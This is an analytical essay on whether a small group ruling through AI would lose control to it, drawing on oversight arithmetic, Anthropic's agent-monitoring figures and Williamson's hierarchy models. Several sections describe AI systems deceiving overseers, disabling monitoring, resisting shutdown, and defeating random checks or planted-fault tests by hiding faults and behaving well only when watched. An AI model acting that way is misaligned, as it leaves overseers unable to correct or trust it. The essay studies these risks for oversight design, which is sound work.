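# Whether a small group that controls advanced AI would lose control to it

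## The question, the argument and the terms

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could allow a few people to take control of a state or much of the world economy, or AI systems could end up in control themselves. Researchers mostly treat these as separate risks, but the first could lead to the second, because a small group that gained power through AI would depend on the same systems to keep it and might lose control of them.

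Suppose that ten people hold final authority over the AI systems that run a country. The systems direct its army and police, collect its taxes, manage its factories and write the reports that the ten read. No court or parliament can overrule the ten, and no foreign state is strong enough to threaten them. Would they stay in command? A *controlling group* is the few people who hold final authority over the most powerful AI systems, and it might be in a company, a government or both. One argument is that such a group would lose control because of the way it has to rule. The main reply is that rulers without rivals are free to be careful.

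### How AI could concentrate power

Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak and Amazon employs about 1.5 million, and whoever leads such an effort has to persuade them that it is acceptable. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar argues that AI workforces could remove this need. Income would move from workers to the owners of capital, small groups with the best systems could do what now takes a large staff, and the first developer to automate its own research might pull far ahead. She sees several routes from there to political power. Someone might seize a government with military AI systems loyal to one official or secretly loyal to their maker. A company might grow rich enough to ignore existing institutions, or the powerful might use AI to keep everyone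 else from understanding what is going on. Hadshar calls much of this speculative and lists reasons power might stay spread out. AI progress could level off, competition could keep good models in many hands, and voters, the press and today's elites would fight to keep what they have.

### The argument that the group would lose control

A group that gained power this way would still have to keep it. The argument that it could not keep it has five premises about the relation between a *principal*, who hands over a task, and a *delegate*, the person or AI system that carries it out.

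1. The group must delegate almost everything. Ten people cannot read every contract or approve every patrol, so AI systems make most decisions for them, including decisions about what an order means.
2. The group cannot check most of what it delegates. Its *oversight bandwidth*, meaning how much of the AI systems' work the ten can check and understand in the time they have, stays roughly fixed while the work grows. Management researchers have long studied the *span of control*, the number of delegates that one supervisor directs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, with the caution that sensitive tasks may need closer oversight at higher cost.
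3. Nobody outside can correct the group. An *external check* is a person or body outside it that can detect, expose or block its mistakes, such as a court, an auditor, a newspaper or a competing laboratory. Rulers with unchallenged power have removed or subdued most of these.
4. Delegates filter what the group knows. Human subordinates may keep quiet about problems when the gap in rank is wide. AI systems have their own version of this: they often give answers that match a user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than 100 experts.
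5. The group's members compete. Each has reason to hide things from the others, to want AI systems with a personal loyalty, and to oppose safeguards that would bind them first.

If a small group delegates heavily to AI systems and checks little of their work, a system that pursues something other than what the group wants can carry on unnoticed. Without outsiders, and with filtered reports, the group also loses the usual ways of finding errors, and rivalry among its members weakens its response to those it does find. Each premise makes loss of control more likely, but none makes it certain by itself. A group that really could check everything would be fairly safe even if it were isolated and quarrelsome. The premises explain only why the group would fail to catch trouble, so there must also be a source of trouble, either AI systems with the wrong goals or people who gradually stop directing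 them.

### The counterargument

The reply starts from the reason developers take risks today. They face *race dynamics*, the pressure to cut safety work because a rival may get ahead first. A company that spends an extra year on testing may lose its lead. A *secure monopolist*, a controlling group with no rival at home or abroad that could overtake or remove it, does not face this pressure. It can hold a new system back for five years, keep human officers in posts that AI could fill more cheaply, and fund safety research without a deadline. It also has a motive to be careful, since few people have more to lose from a disobedient system than those it keeps in power. If the extra time allows enough safety work, the source of trouble shrinks, and the five premises matter much less.

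80,000 Hours accepts the core of this reply. A sole developer would have no competitive pressure to skimp on safety, which might reduce the risk that AI takes over. But the prospect of total power could also make developers race more recklessly, so that the eventual winner has built its systems in a hurry. Regulation and international coordination might reduce the pressure to race without giving anyone a monopoly. The profile treats the net effect on other AI risks as unclear, which seems right because the effect depends so much on how the sole developer gained its position.

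Time also helps with some causes of failure more than others. In *Control Inversion*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that whoever first builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would not control it for long. He gives three reasons. Humans would be trying to control an opponent that is faster and more strategic than they are. Even a system with the right goals would operate so far beyond human understanding that control would become meaningless. And competition, commercial pressure to delegate and the chance that systems spread on their own all undermine careful design. He compares the humans' position to that of a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than the executive does, so that a week out of the office is nearly a year for the staff.

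The third reason mostly doesn't apply to a secure monopolist, but the other two still seem to. Aguirre allows that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory. Developers would have to prove mathematically that their systems behave as specified and extend the systems' abilities only gradually, which he says would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. A ruler without competitors is better placed than anyone to order that reversal. The answer then depends on whether such a ruler would see the need for it in time, and the premises about filtered information and missing outsiders are reasons to doubt it.

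### What control means, and how a group loses it

Much of the writing on loss of control never defines control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. The paper names four requirements. The ten would have to be able to set goals and change them later. They would need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding and intervening. They would also need "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the goals of their subordinates, human or AI, would have to be close enough to their own. Filtered reports impair a group's sensing, limited oversight leaves it with too little capacity, and rivalry can prevent it from agreeing on a goal.

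On this account, whether control has been lost depends on whose control is meant and at what level. Ordinary citizens ruled by the ten have already lost most of their control, while the ten have not. The ten might lose control of tax collection but keep command of the army. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence, and a group of rulers could likewise be overwhelmed by more decisions than it can weigh.

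For a controlling group, *loss of control* means that it can no longer steer, correct or stop the AI systems that act in its name. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues (2025) distinguish three degrees in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. A deviation is minor and easily ended, a bounded loss is severe but people can still interrupt it, and a strict loss is severe and lasting.

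Loss of control can be active or passive. In *active* loss, AI systems resist control by deceiving their overseers, disabling monitoring or evading attempts to shut them down. In *passive* loss, people stop steering because they trust the systems or because the decisions have become too complex to follow. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss, but they also report a randomised experiment relevant to passive loss, in which 2,784 participants did a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correction took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. Governing is very different from labelling data, but a busy ruler faces much the same temptation to leave AI's mistakes uncorrected. Writers use the term *gradual disempowerment* for passive loss that spreads through the economy, the state and culture without AI seizing power.

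*Alignment* is different from control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that the party intends, and as misaligned if it pursues other ones. The paper holds that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, and that people might also control a misaligned system if their safeguards are good enough. The definition is harder to apply to a group. If the ten want different things, no system can be aligned to all of them, and one that is aligned to a single member could bring down the other nine, which would end the rule of the ten but leave a human in command.

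A *hand-off* means deliberately giving decisions to AI systems. It becomes loss of control only if the group cannot take those decisions back or if the arrangement no longer serves the group. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws a similar line. People who delegate may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The danger begins when these no longer offer a realistic way back.

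How much a group hands off depends partly on the kind of obedience it wants. Uuk and colleagues use a scale of four kinds of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a system follows orders literally; under implicit control, it adds common sense; under intention-based control, it works out what the person wants; and under delegated control, it acts on what it expects people to approve, without waiting for an order. Literal obedience easily produces unsafe results, which is a good reason to move up the scale, but each step makes the system harder to predict. Ten people running a country would have to move up the scale anyway, because they could not issue enough orders to rely on explicit control.

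They might also fail to notice when they had gone too far. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends this distinction to AI decision support, where a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal authority. The ten could likewise sign every decree while choosing only among options that the AI had given them.

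### Why the answer matters

If concentrated power tends to lead to AI systems taking control, measures against either risk also reduce the other. Courts, auditors and competing laboratories would then protect the public from rule by a few, and protect everyone, including those few, from AI systems that nobody controls. If a monopoly prevents AI systems from taking control, the measures conflict. Breaking up concentrated power would restart the race to develop AI, while merging all advanced development into a single project, as some propose for safety, would allow more caution but leave a few people in power. Some measures help in either case. 80,000 Hours gives the example of alignment audits, which make it harder for both humans and AI systems to tamper with a model's objectives.

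Writers on power concentration often assume an answer without arguing for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a human power grab would probably come before an AI takeover, because AI systems can seize power more easily with help from willing humans who already have some. It adds that later, stronger systems could not restore the balance, because the people who grabbed power would control them. Aguirre denies that they would have this control. If he is right, and if ambitious people believed him, fewer of them would try to seize power. Hadshar notes that fear of misaligned AI turning on them could deter power-seekers.

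The stakes also depend on whether it would be worse for the group to keep control or to lose it to AI. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards the view that human takeover would be worse. He argues that evolution and life often reward people for selfishness, while developers train AI systems to be honest and kind. He adds that people willing to seize the world are likely to be unusually ruthless, and that some humans are sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in AI. But he acknowledges that an AI takeover would itself be a sign that alignment had failed badly, and that future training may reward task success far more than kindness. He presents the argument as a rough research note, and it relies heavily on how present chatbots behave. If he is right, a policy that lowered the risk of AI takeover by concentrating human power could do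 more harm than good.

The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses *disenfranchisement* to mean that humanity as a species loses its influence over the course of civilisation. A dictatorship doesn't disenfranchise humanity in this sense, because one human still has that influence. Rule by ten people would likewise disempower almost everyone without disenfranchising humanity. If the ten then lost control to their AI systems, humanity would be disenfranchised as well.

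### The state of the evidence

No small group has yet ruled a country through AI systems, so the evidence on whether one would keep control is partial and relies on analogy. Uuk and colleagues wrote the most systematic review of the active route, grading 19 studies of eight properties that loss of control might require, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They rate the risk "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. None of the studies gave strong reason to expect its results to hold in real use, and the systems they tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. The review leaves out passive loss, the route that the five premises describe best.

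The evidence for the passive route comes from other settings: firms whose owners lose track of what happens several layers below them, autocrats who believed false reports, rulers who depended on their guards, and AI companies that now direct large numbers of agents. Each case bears on only one premise and differs from the ten in an important way. Human guards had ambitions of their own, whereas most current AI agents, according to *Intelligent AI Delegation*, arguably have no hidden agenda. AI companies still answer to courts, investors and competitors.

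## How much ten people can oversee: Anthropic's AI agents in 2026

A few companies already run far more AI agents than their managers could watch one by one. An agent here is a running copy of an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published unusually detailed figures about its own agents. These figures give a rough idea of how many agents ten people could oversee.

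### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI used a literature review and brainstorming to split an AI company's research work into more than sixty tasks, then rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.

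At level 3, AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution with no human involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had its own models rate its work on this scale, using internal records such as Slack messages and documents.

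Anthropic rated 26% of the work in August 2026 as level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at level 3. Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work it measured.

The 26% is a rough figure. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. A Claude model might overrate Claude's contribution, and human judgement exercised in conversation leaves fewer traces in Slack than an agent's work does. Neither bias easily explains a jump from under 1% to 26% in six months, though a change in the rating model might explain part of it. A bigger limitation for oversight is that level 4 only requires a person to supervise, so it covers both someone who reads every line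 and someone who glances at a summary.

The index therefore needs accompanying figures on supervision. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that most data on automated AI research comes from capability benchmarks, which don't show whether oversight is keeping pace, and proposes metrics that would.

Anthropic uses automated systems to monitor its AI agents and sends a small number of cases to people. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An online monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters) reports that the monitor judged more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate offline system reviews the agents' transcripts afterwards.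 Each week it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for more automated review and sends about 50 of the highest-priority cases to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people see about one in every one to two million through this channel.

Newer evidence suggests that the pace has kept rising. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, and published the results in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Human researchers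 remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, but METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Employees with access to the best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, based on informal Slack polls and interviews, but people tend to overestimate such gains.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In reply, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

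### One human hour for 13,000 agent-hours

Unlike Anthropic, the ten rulers in the opening example would not have a large staff to supervise their agents. The illustrative calculations below take the agent count from Anthropic and assume the other figures.

Suppose that 30,000 agents run day and night for a year, which comes to about 263 million agent-hours. Ten people who each work 2,000 hours that year, all of it on oversight, would have 20,000 hours between them. Each of those hours would have to cover about 13,000 agent-hours, or a year and a half of one agent's continuous work.

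Ten people could not approve every action. Anthropic's figures for August work out at roughly 45 decisions per agent per hour, so a person who took ten seconds over each could keep up with eight agents, and ten people with eighty. Even the blocked actions would be too many. One in 47,000 of a billion actions is about 21,000 a month, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take slightly more than all the working time the ten have. The 50 escalated cases would be easy to handle, since one of them could spend a full working day on each. People can keep up with any number of agents if software limits how many cases reach them, but their oversight then depends on whether the software sends them the right cases.

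### What random checks can find

Instead of working through the queue, the ten could check finished tasks at random. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of tasks, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, it takes about 30,000 checks to reduce that chance to 5%. At 15 minutes each, those checks would take 7,500 hours, more than a third of the overseers' combined working hours in a year.

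The ten are better placed to oversee the agents than the ratio of hours suggests, because the number of checks needed barely depends on how many tasks the agents complete. Ten times as many agents would need a sample of about the same size. Many agents are also copies of one model, so a fault in one is often present in the others, and a single correction may fix it in all of them.

But the sample finds only a few cases of a fault and leaves the rest in place. If each agent finished one task an hour, about 26,000 tasks a year would contain the fault, and the 30,000 checks would find around three of them. If reviewers notice the fault in a task they check only with probability *d*, they need about 3 ÷ (*p* × *d*) checks, a number that rises quickly as *d* falls.

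| How often the fault occurs | How often a reviewer recognises it | Random checks needed | Working time for ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | Always | 30,000 | 4.5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | Half the time | 60,000 | 9 months |
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 time in 100 | 3 million | 37.5 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 tasks | Always | 3 million | 37.5 years |
| Any rate | Never | No number is enough | No amount is enough |

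Fifteen minutes per check is also optimistic. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. If a proper check of such work took two hours, the time in the first row of the table would grow from 4.5 months to three years.

The formula assumes that faults are accidents, which turn up as often in checked tasks as in unchecked ones and look the same in both. A system that hides faults on purpose can break these assumptions. It can produce work that looks sound during a fifteen-minute check, which pushes *d* towards zero. It can also behave well for years and act only when the stakes are high, in which case the earlier samples were all clean and gave the overseers no evidence of how it would act then. If it can alter the records from which the overseers draw their sample, the sample is no longer random.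 Random selection still helps in one respect, because an agent that cannot tell which tasks somebody will inspect later cannot behave well only on those tasks. The ten would have to keep both the records and the choice of sample out of the agents' reach, and it is hard to see how they could do so if agents also run the computers.

### How people review when there is more to review

A July 2026 study of 802 software developers by He and colleagues suggests that review can remain effective under a heavier load, at least by the usual measures. Output rose to 2.09 times its baseline, while the merge rate (the share of proposed changes that reviewers accept) and the revert rate (the share later undone) stayed flat.

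If the extra work had been much worse, or if reviewers had let obvious faults through, the revert rate should have risen. The result is evidence that review doesn't collapse as soon as volume doubles, but it is weaker evidence that people reviewed as carefully as before. The merge rate could stay flat because reviewers read everything closely and quality held, or because they approved changes out of habit. The revert rate counts only faults that somebody noticed and thought worth undoing, so it misses an unnoticed security hole. Twice as many changes at the same revert rate also means twice as many reverted changes. The ten people would also face a much larger increase in volume than a doubling.

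In September 2026, Help Net Security reported a figure from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that points the other way. More than half of the company's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. As long as that holds, ten people could not run a workforce of this size by themselves. If the 263 million agent-hours consisted of six-hour tasks and half of those tasks needed five minutes of help, the help alone would occupy about 900 full-time staff. Those staff would also see the work regularly, and some might notice that something was wrong. The ten could do without them only once agents rarely needed help, and by then few people would have a reason to look at the work.

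The evidence that people approve AI actions without checking them is less direct. In the labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people corrected AI less often when correcting it took effort. Permission requests from coding agents have the same problem, and developers have begun to remove the requests. According to the newsletter *D.A.D. Week In Review* (The Daily AI Digest, 2026), Anthropic planned to have its coding agent, Claude Code, act on its own by default for most paying subscribers from 14 August 2026. A classifier, a small program that sorts actions into allowed and not allowed, would approve most actions in place of the user.

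The longest stretches without human input had already been growing. The technology site The Decoder reported Anthropic data showing that the median time Claude Code worked between interventions stayed near 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Neither change proves that oversight got worse, since a classifier that examines every action may well catch more than a bored person who clicks "yes". But the user no longer sees most of the actions, and a ruler who made the same switch would get out of the habit of checking.

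### Ashby's law

Some writers think a general theorem settles the matter. In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated the *law of requisite variety*, which says that a regulator, meaning anything that tries to keep a system in a desired state, needs at least as many responses as there are kinds of disturbance. In the simplest version, if a system faces *D* kinds of disturbance and the regulator has *R* responses, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below *D* ÷ *R*. With 30 kinds of disturbance and 10 responses, at least three outcomes remain possible, so a regulator that can accept only one of them will sometimes fail.

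In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) apply the law to companies that use AI agents and conclude that unaided human oversight "fails structurally". They say oversight is adequate only if the variety that human overseers can handle, multiplied by the factor by which their tools increase it, at least equals the variety of the agents' behaviour at its peak.

The law is a sound theorem, but it doesn't make oversight impossible. It depends on the number of kinds of disturbance, and 30,000 agents that make the same three mistakes produce only three kinds. The simple version also assumes that, under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Stopping an agent breaks that assumption, because the outcome is the same whatever the agent was about to do. Anthropic's online monitor relies on this by responding the same way to any action it flags as dangerous.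 The condition also includes the word "unaided", so it allows tools to make up the difference.

The rest of the claim is still a problem for the ten. Stopping agents causes little disruption when it affects one action in 47,000, but a ruler whose police and tax collection run on agents can't stop them all whenever something looks odd. Somebody also has to recognise trouble before stopping it. Telukunta and colleagues cite a related theorem by Ashby and Roger Conant, that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. Ten people who see 50 cases a week could understand those cases well but know little about the rest. Meeting the condition would also require someone to count the kinds of behaviour that call for different responses, and nobody can list in advance everything that agents might do in an open-ended job.

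### Rulers have never read everything

One objection to this arithmetic is that rulers have never known most of what happens in their name. They set goals, choose people, handle the exceptions that reach them and trust their delegates with the rest. If one million officials each work 2,000 hours a year, they work two billion hours in total. Ten leaders working the same hours would have one hour for every 100,000 of those, a far worse ratio than one to 13,000, yet states of that size have lasted for generations.

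The comparison shows that being able to attend to only a small share of the work doesn't by itself make a ruler lose control. If delegates want what the ruler wants, they report their own mistakes and accept correction, and the ruler's few hours go where they are most useful. Unread work then still costs money and sometimes causes harm, but the ruler stays in control. On this view, limited attention leads to loss of control only if the delegates are misaligned.

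However, the ten also need to spend attention finding out whether their delegates are misaligned. AI makes this easier in one respect, because the ten could concentrate on testing one model before they put copies of it to work, whereas a king had to judge thousands of officials one by one. If their monopoly were secure, they could spend years on the tests.

Two things limit this advantage. The tests have to be repeated when the model changes, and METR's report describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. At that pace, overseers would have to repeat the tests every month or so, although a group without competitors could choose to go slower. Agents may also behave differently together than they do alone. Telukunta and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of 24 to 200 AI agents played repeated coordination games and developed shared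 conventions and collective biases that no single agent had shown. Testing one copy or checking one task at a time would have missed them.

Officials and agents also fail differently. Officials have different private interests, and anyone plotting against the ruler has to recruit people who might inform on the plot. Agents built on the same model tend to fail in the same way at the same time, so if one is willing to deceive the ten, the others probably are too. Old states also relied heavily on intermediate officials who watched one another. AI supervisors could fill those posts, at a cost that depends on how many agents each one supervises and how many layers of supervision there are.

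### What AI assistants could add

AI assistants could help the ten people oversee more by shortening each check or by choosing better what to check. Shortening checks helps only modestly. If an assistant cut a check from 15 minutes to 90 seconds, the ten would have the equivalent of 200,000 hours, and the ratio would still be one to 1,300.

Checking the tasks most likely to contain faults helps far more. If an assistant could pick out a set of tasks in which a fault occurred in one of every 100 rather than one of every 10,000, the ten would need about 300 checks to be 95% sure of seeing it, which would take 75 hours instead of 7,500. Anthropic's offline monitor works on this principle when it narrows 100,000 flagged transcripts to 50. Such selection helps only with faults the assistant can detect. If it ranks a faulty task as harmless, it leaves that task out, and the ten are less likely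 to find the fault than if they had checked tasks at random.

Anthropic went back over the bugs that had caused earlier incidents on its claude.ai service and estimated that automatic review by Claude would have stopped roughly a third of them before release, The Decoder reports. That is a useful gain, since the existing process had missed all of these bugs. But two-thirds would still have got through, and these were ordinary bugs that nobody had tried to hide. If ten reviewers each caught a third of the bugs independently, fewer than 2% would get past all ten. Ten copies of one model would let through far more, because they would mostly miss the same bugs.

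The ten could test their assistants by slipping deliberately faulty tasks into the stream. If they planted 300 and the assistants flagged all of them, they could be 95% sure that the assistants miss fewer than one in 100 faults of that kind. Telukunta and colleagues recommend similar fault-injection drills, which engineers use to check that safety mechanisms work in practice. But planted faults only resemble the faults that people can think of, and a misaligned assistant might learn to flag the planted ones and pass the rest.

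The ten could also put more computing into oversight, which would be easier if they had no competitors. In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's AI research computing went to safety work, as did 12% of the computing used in research that AI carried out. Anthropic calls both figures conservative because it counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. The ten could devote half of their computing to monitors, and use several models built in different ways so that their blind spots overlapped less. This would improve the selection of cases that reach them, but together they would still have only 20,000 hours a year to judge those cases.

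## How control weakens through layers: Williamson's model of the firm

Ten people would need layers of AI supervisors to direct a large workforce of agents, so each order would pass through several delegates before an agent carried it out. Large firms work this way too, and economists have asked since the 1960s how much of an owner's intent reaches the workers. *Control loss* is the share of the principal's intent that is lost as orders and reports pass through layers of delegates. It is milder than losing control, since a firm's owner can still dismiss managers and change plans even when control loss is high.

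### Why firms stop growing

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, by the economist Oliver Williamson (1967), tries to explain why firms don't grow without limit. One manager can supervise only so many people, so a firm with more workers needs more levels of managers, and the managers at each level garble some of what they pass on. Williamson took the idea of garbling from the psychologist Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one case eighteen people each copied the previous person's sketch of an owl, and the last sketch was recognisably a cat. Bartlett's participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Williamson argued that managers garble orders on the way down and information on the way up, even if everybody in the firm wants the same thing, and that the garbling is worse if they don't.

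The simplest version of his model has four parts.

1. One owner sits at the top, and everyone above the bottom level directs *s* people. With *n* levels, the bottom level has sⁿ⁻¹ workers, and only they produce anything.
2. A fraction *a* of each delegate's work serves the superior's aims, and the rest is wasted effort. The fractions multiply, so aⁿ⁻¹ of the owner's intent reaches the bottom.
3. Useful output is therefore (a × s)ⁿ⁻¹, which the firm sells at a price *P* per unit.
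4. Each worker at the bottom earns a wage *w*, and each level earns β times as much as the level below it. The total wage bill is roughly w × sⁿ ÷ (s − β).

An extra level multiplies the wage bill by *s* but useful output only by a × s. Costs therefore grow faster than revenue, and beyond some size another level makes the firm less profitable. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of this research, gives the most profitable number of levels:

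n* = 1 + [log(w ÷ P) + log(s ÷ (s − β)) + log(log s ÷ log(a × s))] ÷ log a

This is the point at which further growth adds as much to the wage bill as to revenue.

The best size for a firm depends heavily on *a*, the fraction of the owner's intent that delegates keep at each step. Suppose that each manager directs ten people, that a worker whose whole effort served the owner would produce twice their wage, and that each level earns one and a half times as much as the level below. If *a* is 80%, the best firm has three levels and 100 workers. At 90% it has five levels and 10,000 workers. At 95% it has eleven levels and ten billion workers, more than the world's population. Control loss therefore limits the size of a firm only if a fair amount of intent is lost at every step. Mookherjee points out that Williamson's model takes *a* as given, and that much of the later research has tried to derive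 it from people's incentives.

Rearranging the same condition gives the share of intent that still reaches the bottom of a firm of the best size. That share is a little more than w ÷ P, the ratio of a worker's wage to the value of their work. When the work is worth twice the wage, the owner does best to keep growing the firm until only about 60% of the intent survives. If AI agents did work worth a hundred times what they cost, the owner would do best to keep growing it until little more than 1% survived. The cheaper the delegates are, the more control the owner does best to give up. But this follows only because the model treats the lost work as useless. If the other 99% did harm, growing the firm that far would be a terrible choice.

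### Ten people and a million agents

Suppose the ten direct a million AI agents with a span of control of ten. They instruct 100 supervisors, who instruct 1,000, and so on through 10,000 and 100,000 to the million agents. That takes five steps of delegation and 111,100 supervisors. With a span of up to 100, the ten could instruct 100 supervisors, who instruct 10,000, who instruct the million. That takes three steps and 10,100 supervisors. The share of the ten's intent that reaches the agents is the product of the shares kept at each step.

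| Share of intent kept at each step | Five steps, span of 10 | Three steps, span of up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 73% |
| 95% | 77% | 86% |
| 99% | 95% | 97% |

Better supervisors help more than fewer levels do. Raising the rate per step from 90% to 99% increases the five-step figure from 59% to 95%, while removing two steps increases it only to 73%.

The table also assumes that a supervisor with 100 subordinates supervises each of them as well as a supervisor with ten does. In an extended version of his model, Williamson let the share kept at each step fall as the span widened, using the formula a = exp(−k × s²). If that formula gives 95% at a span of ten, it gives less than 1% at a span of 100, and the flat hierarchy would lose nearly all control. Williamson concluded from the formula that larger firms have more levels and narrower spans, but Mookherjee notes that this conclusion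 seems to depend on the particular formula. There is no obvious reason why an AI supervisor's attention should fall off so steeply, and the ten could run extra copies of an overloaded supervisor. Three steps keep more control than five steps at 95% as long as each of the three keeps more than about 92%.

The effect of a 77% result on the ten depends on how the loss is spread. Every agent might do its job with some flaws, or 770,000 agents might do exactly what the ten want while 230,000 do something else. A mistake also matters more the higher up it occurs. If one of the 100 supervisors directly under the ten misreads an order, 10,000 agents act on the misreading, whereas a supervisor at the lowest level would misdirect only ten. None of this would end the rule of the ten by itself. Many governments would be glad to get 77% of what they ask for, and the ten would stay in charge, though of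 an inefficient state, as long as they could find and correct the worst errors.

### Does supervision stop the loss?

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, replaced Williamson's fixed fraction with employees who choose how hard to work. As Mookherjee describes the model, employees like money and dislike effort. Supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates, and the more time they have for each one, the more likely they are to find out how long that person worked. The employer then pays that person only for the hours worked, while anyone the supervisors have no information about gets full pay. If the owner supervises alone, the firm can't grow far, because with more workers each one is less likely to be checked and the workers slack off. The firm can expand again if the owner hires supervisors and checks them in turn.

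Calvo and Wellisz found that if employees can't tell when they are being watched, the height of the hierarchy sets no limit on the size of the firm. If they can tell, control loss may set one. Employees who might be watched at any moment have a reason to work all the time, so a few checks secure a lot of effort. If they know when the supervisor is there, they have a reason to work only then. Supervisors also remain a modest expense as a firm grows. If each supervisor oversees ten people, there is about one supervisor for every nine workers, however many levels there are. So if unseen checks keep effort high at every level and each worker brings in more than this costs, growth is always profitable.

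Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) say in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* that Camacho and White refuted the theory mathematically in 1981. The result assumes that supervisors report their findings honestly. Mookherjee describes separate research, begun by Jean Tirole in 1986, on supervisors who collude with the people they supervise.

*Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (Qian, 1994) presents a more general model, in which the owner chooses wages, effort, the span of control and the number of levels together. In the best arrangement, pay and effort fall from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom. As the hierarchy grows without better technology, the workers earn less and try less hard. According to Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, Qian also proved that profit keeps rising with size, though by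 less and less, so control loss cannot stop a firm from growing.

In Goubko and Mishin's own model, managers choose how closely to control each subordinate, and complete control is infinitely expensive. A firm's growth has a limit if the cost of a manager rises more than in proportion to the size of the manager's unit, and otherwise it may have none. Goubko and Mishin cite findings that a manager's pay rises by only about 15 to 32% when the unit doubles in size. This suggests that growth has no limit, but they say better estimates of the model's other quantities would be needed to settle the matter.

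For the ten, what happens to control as a hierarchy grows matters more than whether it can keep growing. In Qian's model, the firm earns more as it grows, even though each worker puts less effort into what the owner wants. A ruler could likewise gain from every additional level of agents while commanding a smaller share of what they do. A firm that grows past its best size loses money and may fall behind competitors, but a secure monopolist could keep adding levels without any such warning.

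### A simulation in which control collapses

Williamson's model describes a firm at one moment. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn study what happens over time, when a superior's next order depends on the answers to earlier questions. Their simulation has one superior and one subordinate, both honest and competent. The superior begins with perfect information and sends an order and a request for information. The subordinate answers, and the superior uses the answer to write the next order and request. Messages lose a small random amount of information on the way, but the simulation adds a small constant amount for extra information, such as routine reports, that reaches the superior anyway.

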